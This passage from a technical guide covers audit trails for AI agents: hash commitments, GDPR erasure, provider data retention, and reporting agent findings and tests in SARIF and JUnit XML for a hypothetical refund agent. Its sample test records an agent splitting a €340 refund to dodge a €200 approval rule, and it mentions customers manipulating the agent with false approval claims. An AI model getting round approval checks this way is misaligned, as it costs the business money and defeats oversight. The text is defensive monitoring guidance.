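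The auditor can forward the value, salt and proof to anyone, who can then verify them too. Farley leaves limits on recipients, expiry and revocation to a later revision. The draft also allows a receipt to contain both a root and a `payload_digest`. If the shop commits to the amount with a salt but also publishes an unsalted hash of the arguments, an attacker can test guesses against that hash.

Most receipts may not need the tree. For web tokens that don't need one, Farley points to SD-JWT, a published IETF specification that lists the salted hashes instead. A list for a dozen fields takes less than 400 bytes in binary form.

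### Erasing the data but keeping the chain

Suppose the customer asks the shop to erase their data and no law requires the shop to keep it. The shop deletes the email address, the complaint and their salts. The receipt still contains the same root, so its signature remains valid and the next receipt's link still matches. The EDPB describes a similar result for blockchains, where a transaction loses its meaning but remains in place so that people can check the others. If the receipt itself had contained the email address, deleting it would have broken both the signature and the link.

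The shop also has to delete the salts in its backups and have the auditor delete any copies. Farley allows software to derive salts from one master secret per customer, as long as erasing one customer's secret doesn't affect anyone else's commitments. That would make it easier to erase a customer who appears in hundreds of receipts, but the draft recommends fresh random salts as the simpler default.

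Fields left in plain text can undo this protection. The execution record contains the reference `PAY-88213`, which the payment company's records link to the customer. Under the EDPB's guidelines, what stays on the chain must not identify the person directly, and the controller (here the shop) must erase other data that would reasonably allow indirect identification. The payment reference should therefore be a committed field too.

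Another method is to encrypt the content and destroy the key. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* warns that revoking a key makes all the data it protects in a workspace permanently inaccessible. To fulfill one customer's request without losing other customers' data, the shop would need a separate key for each customer. The EDPB cautions that encrypted personal data are still personal data, and destroying a key helps little if someone copied it earlier or if the encryption is later broken.

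A shop could also use erasure to hide an unapproved refund, deleting the values and salts and citing privacy law as the reason. To guard against this, the shop should sign a record of every erasure, with the date, the reason and the fields affected, and have someone outside the refund team approve it. An auditor should investigate if, for example, half the erasures concern refunds without an approver.

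### Are hashes still personal data?

The EDPB generally treats a hash of personal data as personal data, even if the hash is salted. Once the controller deletes the salt, the hash should no longer be linkable to the original, as long as the salt never leaked and the hash function remains secure. The EDPB views "perfectly hiding" commitments more favorably, saying they become useless once the data and the secret needed to check them are gone.

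Farley's commitments probably belong with the salted hashes. A "perfectly hiding" commitment reveals nothing even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, whereas a salted SHA-256 hash protects only against attackers with limited power. With a 32-byte salt the practical difference is tiny, but the shop's lawyers shouldn't assume that the more favorable passage applies.

The guidelines also say that if personal data must go on a chain, a commitment or keyed hash is better than the data themselves. But they later advise against putting hashed personal data on a chain at all, because erasure is so difficult.

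The EU's highest court held in *EDPS v SRB* that whether data are personal can depend on who is processing them, according to *Hashing, Pseudonymization, and the Evolving Boundaries of Personal Data Protection*, an analysis by the law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec. A witness that stores only final hashes, with no access to salts or content, may therefore hold no personal data even though the shop does. The law firm Slaughter and May criticizes the final guidelines for not explaining when hashing amounts to anonymization after that ruling. For now, the shop should treat its commitments as personal data for as long as it can obtain the salts.

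### What model providers keep

The model's provider may also have a copy of the conversation. Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store prompts and responses after processing the request. The table below gives the published terms from OpenAI's data controls page, Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google Cloud's page on abuse monitoring. The Google figure dates from September 2025 and may have changed.

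| Provider and arrangement | What it keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| OpenAI, Responses API default | Response data | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI, zero retention | No prompts or responses on eligible services, except images flagged as possible child abuse material | Not stated for those images |
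| Anthropic, standard API | Inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, flagged content | Inputs and outputs; classifier scores | Up to 2 years; up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and outputs | 30 days |
| Anthropic, hosted agents | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Google Cloud, abuse monitoring | Logged prompts | Up to 30 days |

Anthropic's developer documentation and help page are not quite consistent about data retention. The documentation says Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for the Fable and Mythos models, while the help page describes deletion within 30 days for API users generally. A customer who needs certainty should rely on the contract.

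If a reviewer examined the September refund three months later, the ordinary 30-day copies would be gone with or without a zero-retention contract. Such a contract therefore removes little from the audit trail except an independent copy during the first month. Either way, the shop must record the prompts itself, and its own copy remains subject to the GDPR.

A "zero retention" contract also covers less than its name suggests. Anthropic excludes its hosted agents and its connector for MCP servers, and it may still keep flagged content for up to two years. OpenAI warns that outside MCP servers follow their own retention policies. If the shop exports traces containing customers' messages, the monitoring company holds those messages under its own terms.

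Providers are now moving data storage to their customers. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models in June 2026, because some attacks only show up across many requests. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that businesses can now keep those 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans the data there and alerts the customer to possible problems. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the system's case files contain no prompts or responses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which customers investigate alerts using information in their own systems. Customers therefore need to keep the data itself, because they could not investigate an alert using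 only hashes.

### What hashes alone can't bring back

Suppose the shop kept only a plain hash of each message, and the customer says the complaint included the sentence "If the parcel turns up by Friday, I don't want the refund." If the customer still has the exact message, the reviewer can hash it and compare the result with the stored hash. A match is strong evidence that the harness received those words. If nobody has the message, the reviewer can't recreate it from the hash.

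A genuine copy of a message may also fail to match the recorded hash because an email program changed a line break, so the harness should hash the message exactly as it arrived and record which version it hashed.

Hashes can't be searched for meaning either. A reviewer who suspects that several customers tricked the agent by writing "your colleague already approved this" could search 10,000 full conversations in minutes. With only hashes, the reviewer would have to guess each entire message. Whoever still has the originals also decides which ones the reviewer sees, so the shop could produce the messages that help its case and claim to have lost the rest.

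Salted commitments have the same limits, and once the shop deletes the salt, even a customer with an exact copy of the message can't prove that it matches the commitment. For refunds above €200, the shop should probably keep the full text and the salts in a restricted store until a fixed deletion date, and put only the commitments in the chain. The date should fall after the period in which a customer or auditor is likely to dispute a payment, because a later dispute will have to rely on whatever the customer and the payment company kept.

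## How is SARIF used to report findings about agents?

An organization that keeps good records still needs to check them against its rules, usually with a program, and report the findings. SARIF, a shared JSON format for the findings of code-checking tools, can hold such a report. It suits findings about an agent's code better than those about its behavior.

The standards organization OASIS developed SARIF because software teams often run several checking tools on the same code, and results in different formats are tedious to combine. OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.0* (2018) was the first draft for public review, and its members approved version 2.1.0 in March 2020. The current text, OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Plus Errata 01* (2023), corrects mistakes but doesn't change what software must do to conform.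 The OASIS committee was still working on version 2.2 in December 2025, when Hagen's *Motion to approve and merge PR #748 into editor revision 2025-12-04* (2025) proposed a small addition.

### The parts of a SARIF file

A SARIF file contains one or more **runs**, each of which is one execution of the checking tool. A program that checks 500 of the agent's conversations in one go therefore produces one run. Each run names the **tool**, usually lists the **rules** the tool applied, and gives the **results**. A result normally names the rule, describes the problem in a message and points to a **location**, such as line 42 of a file.

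Suppose the gateway skipped the €200 check and paid the €340 with the `approval` field set to `null`. A program that later reads the audit trail, stored as one record per line, could report this (with invented, shortened hashes):

```json
{
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "runs": [{
    "tool": {"driver": {
      "name": "trail-checker",
      "version": "1.4.0",
      "rules": [{
        "id": "REFUND-200",
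        "shortDescription": {
          "text": "Refunds above €200 need approval before payment."}
      }]
    }},
    "invocations": [{"executionSuccessful": true}],
    "columnKind": "unicodeCodePoints",
    "artifacts": [{
      "location": {"uri": "trail/run-7731.jsonl"},
      "hashes": {"sha-256": "e21b..."}
    }],
    "results": [{
      "ruleId": "REFUND-200",
      "ruleIndex": 0,
      "kind": "fail",
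      "level": "error",
      "message": {
        "text": "The gateway paid €340 on order A-1029 without a recorded approval. The shop may have lost money. Look for an approval outside the trail; if there is none, treat the payment as unauthorized."},
      "locations": [{"physicalLocation": {
        "artifactLocation": {"uri": "trail/run-7731.jsonl"},
        "region": {"startLine": 4}}}],
      "partialFingerprints": {"runAndRecord/v1": "58fd..."},
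      "codeFlows": [{"threadFlows": [{"locations": [
        {"location": {
          "message": {"text": "Refund allowed; approval is null."},
          "physicalLocation": {
            "artifactLocation": {"uri": "trail/run-7731.jsonl"},
            "region": {"startLine": 3}}}},
        {"location": {
          "message": {"text": "Payment company confirms €340."},
          "physicalLocation": {
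            "artifactLocation": {"uri": "trail/run-7731.jsonl"},
            "region": {"startLine": 4}}}}
      ]}]}]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The message is long because OASIS requires it to cover, to the extent the tool has the information, where the problem is, what triggered the report, the risk, and how the reader could respond, including when to dismiss the report. The file hash identifies the exact version of the trail that the finding applies to.

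### The fields that matter for review

The `kind` field holds the outcome of a check. Its six values cover the three possible answers to a rule (complied, violated, undecidable) and a few more:

| `kind` | Meaning | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `pass` | The tool checked the rule and found no problem | A supervisor approved the refund before payment |
| `fail` | The tool found a problem | The approval field is `null` |
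| `open` | The tool had too little information to decide | The log has no approval field |
| `review` | A person has to decide | An email that might identify a customer |
| `notApplicable` | The rule doesn't apply to this target | A conversation without a refund |
| `informational` | A fact, not a problem | The version of the model |

The `open` value is especially useful for audit trails. The simple log recorded amounts but no approvals, so an accurate checker would report an `open` result for each of the 600 refunds above €200. A checker that could report only problems would have to flag all 600 or omit them.

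The `level` field gives the severity of a failure as `error`, `warning` or `note`. A failure with no severity set anywhere counts as a `warning`. If a tool leaves out `kind`, readers must treat the result as `fail`, even if the tool had not reached a decision.

The next two fields help people follow a finding over time. `partialFingerprints` contains values that let a results database recognize the same problem in a later scan, even if lines added above it have changed its line number. `baselineState` compares a result with an earlier run and marks it `new`, `unchanged`, `updated` or `absent`. A release reviewer can use it to see which problems have appeared since the previous release. But `absent` means only that the tool no longer reported the problem, since someone may have fixed it or switched off the rule.

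A team that decides not to fix a problem can add a **suppression**, which marks the result for other software to hide. A suppression can have a status (`accepted`, `underReview` or `rejected`) and a written justification. OASIS explains that teams often have to show an auditor that they looked at every required finding and either fixed it or deliberately left it. But the justification is optional, and the standard has no field for who accepted the suppression or when. The shop could put both in the `properties` object that SARIF provides for extra data.

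A program that converts between the shop's decision records and SARIF could easily mix up their empty values. In the decision record, `null` in the approval field means that nobody approved. In SARIF, `null` in the suppressions field means that the tool has no information about suppressions, while an empty list means that it has the information and nobody has suppressed the result.

Results can also refer to a **taxonomy**, a set of categories that the tool's maker or someone else defines. One example is the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of types of software flaw. The shop could define its own taxonomy with a category for each of its compliance controls, so that an auditor can retrieve every finding about the approval of large payments.

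**Code flows** are the closest thing in SARIF to a trace. A code flow lists, in order, the steps that led to a problem, and each step can have a time, a message and the values of relevant variables. A code flow can contain several parallel sequences, which may come from different machines, so a support agent and its sub-agent could each have its own sequence. A step doesn't need a location in the code. In one of OASIS's examples, an outside program locks a file, and the only description of that step is the message "File is now locked."

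However, the tool may leave steps out of a code flow. The two-step sample above omits the customer's message and the account lookup. A reviewer should use the code flow to find the right part of the audit trail and then read the trail itself.

### Scanning an agent before release

Before the shop launches its agent, a scanner can check the harness code, configuration files, agent instructions and tool definitions. It might report that `issue_refund` calls the payment system without calling the approval check, that a tool inserts the model's text directly into a database command, or that a configuration file contains a payment key. SARIF was designed for findings like these, which each have a file and usually a line number.

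Agent Audit, which is unrelated to Sharif's Agent Audit Trail format, is a scanner of this kind. Nian and colleagues cite its 617 findings in six open-source projects. About 64% of the findings concerned tool misuse, meaning ways an agent could use its tools harmfully. This fits the idea that much of an agent's risk lies in what its tools can do.

A finding is a match with one of the scanner's rules, and it isn't clear from the total how many of the 617 are real flaws that someone could exploit. The 64% also depends on the rules, because a scanner with many rules about tools and few about memory will mostly report problems with tools. Comparing the average of about 103 findings per project with other software would require knowing how much code each project has.

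A scan before release also can't show what the agent will do. The code may contain an approval check that a manager later turns off. With the Model Context Protocol, the harness fetches the list of tools from a server while the agent runs, so the tool descriptions may change after the scan. The shop should save the definitions it scanned and include their hashes in the SARIF file.

A SARIF file should also identify the exact version of the code. OASIS recommends recording enough to find that version permanently, and warns that the name of a branch in Git, the version control system, may not be enough. A branch called `main` can contain different code in December than it did in September. The identifier of a commit, which is a single saved change, always refers to the same version.

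### Reporting what an agent did in a recorded run

The second use of SARIF is to report rule violations that have already happened, as in the sample. SARIF was designed for static analysis tools, which OASIS defines as looking for problems "without executing the program." The unapproved refund, however, happened while the agent was running, at 14:02 on September 3, and there may be no faulty line of code to point to. The cause could be a line in the harness, a missing setting, a sentence in the agent's instructions or an unlucky choice by the model.

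The standard leaves some room for this use. Its definition of a step in a code flow covers tools that monitor a program as well as tools that simulate one, and results can concern anything with an address, including the stored text of an HTTP response. The sample therefore points to a line of the audit trail. However, code review software may not be able to open the trail, and copying it into the code repository to fix this would show customers' data to every developer.

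Assay is a tool that checks recorded runs against rules and can block a proposed code change. Its draft *PR Gate Output Contracts Specification v1* (2026) requires at least one location for every result. If there is no real file and line, the software must substitute a **synthetic location**, such as the policy file or Assay's own configuration file. The OASIS standard only recommends locations, but GitHub may reject an upload that contains a result without one.

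A synthetic location gets the file accepted, but it can mislead. If the alert for the €340 refund points to `policy.yaml`, a developer may conclude that the €200 rule is wrong, when the fault is that the gateway never applied it. The message should include a note that the location is a placeholder, along with the run and record numbers.

Assay converts its own outcomes to SARIF's severity levels as follows:

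| Outcome in Assay | Level in SARIF |
|---|---|
| Fail or Error | `error` |
| Warn or Flaky | `warning` |
| Info or anything else | `note` |

The first row turns both "Fail" and "Error" in Assay into `error`. A "Fail" can mean that the agent broke a rule, while an "Error" can mean that a model judging the agent's answer timed out. A reviewer who counts the `error` results will therefore mix violations with checks that never finished. SARIF has better places for an unfinished check, such as an `open` result or a notification about the tool's own problems.

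Recorded runs can also produce far more findings than code does, because one mistake in the harness may cause thousands of violations. Assay must cut the list if it would exceed GitHub's limits, and the specification sets out how:

1. Count the results that qualify for the file, which leaves out passes.
2. Put failures and errors first, then warnings, and sort equal results in a fixed way, for example by test name.
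3. Keep as many as fit.
4. Record in the file that the list is incomplete and how many results are missing.

If 7,000 results qualify and the file holds 5,000, the recorded `omitted_count` is 2,000. Because the order is fixed, the same run always produces the same file, which makes the file easier to reproduce. However, among equally severe results, those from tests late in the order are always omitted first. If more than 5,000 errors come before the refund test, someone who reads only the SARIF file won't learn of the unapproved refund.

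The number of omitted findings goes into a field that isn't part of the SARIF standard, so general SARIF software may not display it. Assay's specification also calls for a readable notice, for example in the run's description. Under the specification, readers should assume that any SARIF file may be incomplete and take the true totals from Assay's separate summary file.

#### Old events and new scans

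SARIF's fields for tracking a problem over time suit problems that remain until someone fixes them, such as a faulty line of code. A refund happens once, so if the shop checks each week's conversations separately, the violation from September 3 will be missing from the next week's file and can be marked `absent`. OASIS suggests that a results database might respond to an `absent` result by closing the issue. The €340 case could then be closed automatically, even though nobody has recovered the money or repaired the gateway.

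Fingerprints cause a similar problem. If the shop computes them from the rule and the synthetic location, 50 unapproved refunds may look like one problem that occurred 50 times. The fingerprint in the sample comes from the run and record numbers instead, so each refund gets its own, and checking the same trail twice gives the same fingerprints.

The shop could also report the cause and the events separately. The standard has an `occurrenceCount` field, and OASIS gives the example of a checker that uses activity logs to count how many times users reached the faulty location. Similarly, one finding about the missing approval check could point to the right line of the gateway's code, with a count of 50. Developers would get one problem to fix and close, while the list of 50 payments would go to the finance team, which has to deal with each of them.

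### What GitHub accepts and displays

GitHub code scanning reads SARIF files and shows the results as alerts next to the code. This is convenient for findings about an agent because developers already look there. But GitHub accepts only files within certain limits, and it may keep only part of an accepted file. GitHub's *SARIF results exceed one or more limits* lists most of the current limits, and *Troubleshooting SARIF uploads* gives the file size limit.

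| Item | Most that GitHub accepts | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 10 MB | All |
| Runs per file | 20 | All |
| Rules per run | 25,000 | All |
| Results per run | 25,000 | The 5,000 most severe |
| Locations per result | 1,000 | 100 |
| Code-flow steps per result | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts per repository | 1,000,000 | All |

A run with 24,000 results therefore uploads, but 19,000 of them don't appear, while a run with 26,000 results fails to upload. The failure may be safer for an auditor because it is hard to miss.

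Older instructions are still online and differ from these. GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning*, in the edition for a server version discontinued in June 2022, gives a limit of 5,000 results per upload and states that GitHub ignores the rest. Someone who relies on it won't expect GitHub to reject a run with 26,000 results. Other services have their own limits. Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for software teams, allows up to 5,000 results per run.

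Upload instructions from two years ago may also fail now. GitHub's *Code scanning will stop combining multiple SARIF runs* (2025) announced that uploads would fail if one file contains several runs with the same tool and category. If the shop checks its refund agent and its delivery agent with the same tool and puts both runs in one file, it has to give each run a different category.

GitHub also uses only some of SARIF's fields. In 2022, it used each result's message, severity, code flows and first location, along with one fingerprint based on the content of the line. Its list of supported fields didn't include `kind`, `baselineState`, `suppressions` or `invocations`. If GitHub still ignores `kind`, a checker that reports every approved refund as a `pass` could fill the page with alerts about refunds that were fine. The shop should first try a small sample file with one result of each kind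 to see what appears.

GitHub warns that temporary folders, generated file names and changing hashes in a location can make it treat an old problem as new at every scan. A location such as `trail/run-7731.jsonl` is stable as long as the shop keeps the name, but a checker that first copies the trail to a folder named after the current time would create duplicate alerts. If a repository reaches a million alerts, GitHub blocks all further uploads, and the owner has to ask GitHub's support staff to delete the excess.

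GitHub's page may lack the suppression's justification, the undecided results and any results beyond the first 5,000, so the shop should keep the original SARIF file with its other evidence and treat the page as a view of that file.

### Why an empty file doesn't prove that a system is clean

The smallest valid SARIF file under the OASIS standard contains a version number, a tool name and an empty list of results. It could come from a scanner that checked every file and found nothing, a scanner run on an empty folder, or a person writing it by hand.

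The standard describes three signs that the results may be incomplete:

- The `executionSuccessful` field is `false`, so the tool failed to start or ended badly.
- The tool wrote a notification at the level `error`, for example because one of its rules crashed.
- The list of results is `null` instead of empty, so the analysis never began.

A reader has to check all three because they can conflict. OASIS's own long example, which is meant to show as many fields as possible, sets `executionSuccessful` to `true`. A few lines earlier, an `error` notification reports that a rule crashed and the tool disabled it. That run failed by the standard's definition, but a program that read only `executionSuccessful` would accept it.

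The first two signs also depend on optional parts of the file. The smallest valid file has no `invocations` section, so it has no success field or notifications. A reviewer who finds no warning in such a file still doesn't know whether the scan worked.

Even a scan that worked may have covered too little. OASIS's recommended basic examples list only those files in which the tool found a problem, so a clean report in that style would list no files at all. To make an empty result useful, the shop should have the checker list everything it examined, with hashes, along with the version of the code, the rules that were switched on and a `pass` for each rule. An auditor could then run the same tool on the same files and compare the results, a use that OASIS mentions as a reason for including hashes. (This works less well if the checker itself relies on a language model, which may answer differently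 the second time.)

When the checker reads recorded runs, it can only find violations that the trail recorded. If the gateway crashed and lost the record of an unapproved refund, the checker will miss that refund. The monthly comparison with the payment company's list can reveal such gaps. If the payment company made 10,000 refunds and the checker read 9,400, then 600 refunds went unchecked, even if the checker reported no violations.

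### Confirming a finding

A `fail` means that a tool reported a problem, and tools are often wrong. OASIS defines a false positive as a result that a user decides isn't a problem, which leaves the final judgment to people. A rule can include an estimate, usually from whoever wrote the rule, of how often its findings are right. In 2022, GitHub used these estimates to put the more reliable alerts first.

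ATLANTIS, an automated system for finding and repairing security flaws, used a stricter standard for accepting SARIF reports. It was built for the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which systems had to judge whether SARIF reports of supposed flaws were correct. ATLANTIS was designed to accept a report only if it had an input that triggered the flaw or a patch that matched the report.

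Requiring proof of a finding works well for deciding which reports to believe but poorly for deciding that software is safe, because a real flaw may be hard to trigger. A reviewer who uses this rule should leave an unproven finding unresolved until someone has a reason to reject it.

Findings about agents are harder to prove. Suppose a scanner reports that the refund tool can pay without approval. A tester could send made-up complaints to a copy of the agent connected to the payment company's test system, and a single unapproved test payment of €340 would confirm the finding. But the model may call the refund tool in only 3 of 20 attempts, so one attempt without a payment wouldn't refute the finding. Sending the refund request straight to the gateway would be quicker, since the approval check is supposed to work whatever the model does.

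A reviewer can confirm a finding about a past event from records, without reproducing the event. For the €340 refund, the reviewer would look up `PAY-88213` in the payment company's books to confirm that the money moved, then search the supervisors' chat messages for an approval that never reached the gateway. If there is one from before the payment, the refund was authorized but not recorded properly. SARIF has no field for "confirmed," but a result can link to attached files and to the team's ticket for the problem, so the reviewer can keep the evidence with the finding either way.

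## How is JUnit XML used to report tests of agents?

Someone deciding whether to release an agent wants to know which tests it took and the result of each, as well as the findings listed in a SARIF file. JUnit XML is the usual format for these test results. It lists passes as well as failures, and most software that builds and tests code can already read it. But programmers designed it for tests that give the same result every time, while an agent may follow a rule on one attempt and break it on the next.

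### Where the format came from

At first, JUnit couldn't write XML reports. According to a task in the bug tracker of Qt, an application toolkit, their layout came from Apache Ant, a program for building Java software that could also run JUnit tests. Many people came across these reports through Jenkins, a server that builds and tests code automatically, and other testing tools then adopted the layout.

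JUnit XML has no official specification. A reply to a bug report at Apache explains that Ant never published a schema, a machine-readable list of what a file may contain. Later tools, including Surefire, which runs tests for the Maven build system, extended Ant's output in different ways, so there are several dialects. Since version 2, xUnit, a widely used Jenkins plugin, has officially supported the Ant and Surefire dialects, and users of other dialects have to supply a conversion file. Pytest, the Python testing tool, can write two versions of the format, and cocotb's *JUnit Tests Report Reference* promises compatibility with only the newer one, `xunit2`.

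These differences can stop a file from loading. In the Jenkins bug report *jUnit output of pytest/Selenium test fail to parse*, a user reports that the plugin rejected a file because a suite had a `skips` attribute and a case had a `file` attribute. The maintainers closed the report as "Not A Defect". Yet Testmo, which makes test management software, lists `file` as a commonly supported attribute in its guide *Common JUnit XML Format & Examples*. A team can check for this problem by trying a sample file in the software its reviewers will use.

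### What a file contains

| Element | Meaning | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `testsuite` | A group of cases | All tests of the €200 rule |
| `testcase` | One test | A customer asks for €340 and nobody approves it |
| `failure` | The test ran and a check failed | The agent paid without approval |
| `error` | Something unexpected broke during the test | The test payment system crashed |
| `skipped` | The test did not run | No test data for stored cards |
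| `properties` | Names and values, such as a version number | The model and the policy digest |
| `system-out`, `system-err` | Text that the test printed | The path to a trace |

JUnit XML has no element for a pass. A test case counts as passed if it contains no `failure`, `error` or `skipped` element, so any problem that the reporting software fails to record looks like a pass.

Before releasing the support agent, the shop might produce this file, with each case run 20 times against a test copy of the payment system:

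```xml
<?xml version="1.0" encoding="UTF-8"?>
<testsuite name="refunds-above-200" tests="5" failures="1"
           errors="1" skipped="1" time="1188.4"
           timestamp="2026-08-28T09:15:00">
  <properties>
    <property name="agent_version" value="3.4.1"/>
    <property name="model" value="example-model-2026-08"/>
    <property name="policy_digest" value="sha256:c07d..."/>
    <property name="judge_model" value="example-judge-2026-07"/>
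    <property name="trials_per_case" value="20"/>
    <property name="required_passes" value="20"/>
  </properties>
  <testcase classname="refunds" name="pays_90_without_approval"
            time="301.4"/>
  <testcase classname="refunds" name="holds_340_until_approved"
            time="388.0"/>
  <testcase classname="refunds" name="does_not_split_340" time="402.7">
    <failure type="LimitAvoided"
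             message="19 of 20 trials passed; 20 required">
Trial 14: two issue_refund calls of 170 EUR for one order, no approval.
    </failure>
    <system-out>Trace: traces/does-not-split-340/trial-14.json</system-out>
  </testcase>
  <testcase classname="refunds" name="email_promises_nothing_while_held"
            time="96.3">
    <error type="JudgeUnavailable"
           message="Scoring model timed out in 6 of 20 trials"/>
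  </testcase>
  <testcase classname="refunds" name="pays_back_to_same_card" time="0">
    <skipped message="Test payment system has no stored cards"/>
  </testcase>
</testsuite>
```

Property names have no standard either, so the shop invented `trials_per_case`, and a general-purpose viewer will at best display it. The trace is in `system-out` because many tools accept properties on a suite but not on a case. For tools that do accept case properties, Testmo recommends one named `attachment`, which can hold a file path, a URL or the encoded contents of a small file.

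### How agent tools fill in the format

Waza is Microsoft's command-line tool for testing agent skills, which are packaged instructions for one kind of task. Adding `--reporter junit:results.xml` to its run command writes the results to a JUnit XML file. In Waza's March version, according to the package documentation *reporting* (2026), an evaluation run becomes a test suite and a task becomes a test case. Failures, errors and skips each have their own element. The test cases have no properties or attached output, so the trace of a bad run has to be kept in a separate file.

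Waza scores each run with "graders". Microsoft's *CLI Commands* describes one that can forbid a tool completely, which suits a case where nobody has approved a refund and the agent shouldn't pay anything. This grader can also match patterns in commands and file paths, but not amounts. To catch two payments of €170, the shop would write a short program, which Waza accepts as another kind of grader.

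A setting called `max_attempts` could hide this problem. According to *Waza*, the main documentation page for Microsoft's tool of the same name, the tool reruns a task when a grader fails, up to the chosen number of attempts. The default is one. With three, an agent that obeys the €200 rule only 80% of the time would pass 99% of the time, since it would have to break the rule three times in a row to fail. Waza's JSON results include the number of attempts, but the March mapping to JUnit XML has no field for it. Retries make sense when a network connection drops, but not when the agent has paid a refund without approval, because it gets only one attempt at each conversation with a real customer.

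Salesforce, which sells business software and agents, also supports JUnit XML: its *agent test results* describes a command that fetches a finished agent test run and prints the results as tables by default, or as JUnit XML on request. The tables show the expected value, actual value and score for each case. An extra option lists the actions the agent invoked, but the documentation describes it only for the tables, so a team should check whether the XML includes them. Tests run in the background unless the user chooses to wait for them. The results command writes no file if a test is still running, so an automated release process should stop if the file is missing.

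The third tool, `agents-eval`, belongs to an agent framework for PHP. Instructor PHP's *Running Evals* lists four verdicts: passed, failed, scored and skipped. "Scored" means the agent missed a soft target, such as a politeness score of at least 0.8. JUnit XML has no equivalent. In strict mode, the tool reports such a case as a `failure`. Otherwise it doesn't, so the case presumably looks like a pass to anyone who reads only the XML. Uncaught errors and broken rules both get the verdict "failed".

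### How many times should a case run?

If the shop had run `does_not_split_340` only once, it would most likely have recorded a pass. Twenty trials revealed the problem, and they also allow an estimate of how often it occurs. The observed pass rate is 95%, but 20 trials leave a lot of uncertainty about the true rate. The simplest textbook formula gives an interval of 85% to 105%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval behaves better for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of trials, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

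```
middle = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                      = 0.877
margin = z · √(p(1-p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)         = 0.114
```

The interval therefore runs from about 76% to 99%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate in roughly 95% of experiments. The agent might split as few as one refund in a hundred or as many as almost one in four. Even 20 passes in 20 trials would give an interval from 84% to 100%. To show with 95% confidence that the agent passes at least 99% of the time, the shop would need 299 passes in a row.

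The calculation assumes the trials are independent. Instructor PHP's tool starts a fresh session for every trial, so the agent doesn't see its earlier answers. The user also sets a required pass rate. The tool multiplies this rate by the number of trials and rounds up to get the number of passes required, so `--repeat=5 --pass-rate=0.8` requires four. The documentation's example is a refund case that passes four times out of five.

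Five trials are too few to judge an agent reliably, though. An agent with a true pass rate of 60% would meet the 80% standard about a third of the time, and an agent with a true rate of exactly 80% would miss it about a quarter of the time. The team should also set the required rate according to how much harm a failure would do. An 80% rate might be enough for the tone of an email, but the shop requires 20 passes out of 20 when testing for unapproved payments, since a single failed trial proves that the agent can make one.

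Repeating a test multiplies its cost, because each trial runs the agent again and usually a scoring model too. Instructor PHP suggests saving repetition for nightly or pre-release tests, or for cases with a history of unstable results. The shop can save more by testing the gateway's approval check directly, which takes only a few requests, and using agent trials only for what that check doesn't cover, such as split refunds.

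JUnit XML has no standard place for any of this. The sample puts the count in a failure message, but a case that passed has no message, so its count has to come from the suite's properties. Writing each trial as its own case would make the totals accurate, but most viewers would then show them as 20 unrelated tests. The closest fit is in the dialect documented by junitparser, a Python library, which has elements for "flaky" and "rerun" failures. Surefire uses the flaky kind for a test that failed and then passed on a retry, which keeps a record of the failure but still counts the case as a pass.

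### When the scoring model is the problem

Software can count refunds, but a person or another language model, usually called a **judge**, has to decide whether an email promised money too early. If the judge times out, the test has shown nothing about the agent, so the case should be an `error`. Recording a `failure` would attribute the outage to the agent, and recording neither would make the case count as a pass.

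Assay, the tool for checking recorded runs, makes this distinction in its exit code, the number that a program returns when it finishes:

| Exit code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All tests passed | |
| 1 | At least one test failed | The agent split a refund |
| 2 | Configuration or user error | The trace file is missing |
| 3 | Infrastructure or judge unavailable | The judge timed out |

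A separate file, `summary.json`, gives a more exact reason, such as `E_RATE_LIMIT` or `E_TIMEOUT`. But Assay's JUnit file, like its SARIF file, doesn't separate failures from errors. The draft specification puts both in a `failure` element, although JUnit XML has an element for each. A program also returns only one exit code, so the code can't show that a run had both a timeout and a split refund. The optional totals in `summary.json` count passed, failed, warned and skipped tests, but not errors.

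Assay can also report how steady the judge was. Suppose it asks a judge about 20 emails, three times each, and two further emails go unscored because the service is down:

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `abstain_rate` | Evaluations in which the judge was too uncertain to decide | 1 of 20, or 5% |
| `flip_rate` | Evaluations in which swapping the order of the material changed the outcome | 2 of 20, or 10% |
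| `consensus_rate` | Evaluations in which all the samples agreed | 17 of 20, or 85% |
| `unavailable_count` | Runs in which the judge could not be reached | 2 |

The specification forbids counting an outage as an abstention, which would make a judge on an unreliable network appear to abstain more often than it does. The flip rate can be approximate. If the software doesn't know what the verdict would have been in the other order, it may count any swapped evaluation in which the samples disagreed as a flip. All four measures are optional.

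According to the documentation for ASSERT, a testing framework from Microsoft, content filters may stop a judge from engaging with the harmful material it is supposed to score, and the run then finishes normally with missed violations or incomplete verdicts. In JUnit XML, a test case with no recorded failure, error or skip counts as passed, so the reporting software should write an `error` for every case that has no complete verdict.

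A judge can make the same mistake three times, so high consensus doesn't mean that it's right either. In Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, judges typically agreed with human reviewers 80–90% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other about 90% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, which describes tests that the institute ran with government partners from several countries, reports more disagreement. In the part that Singapore led, two judge models disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on whether an agent had acted safely, and in most languages they were more lenient than the people. The tasks and models differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a team shouldn't assume that its own judge will agree with people as often as Microsoft's did. It can have people score a sample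 of the cases and report how often the judge agreed with them alongside the test results.

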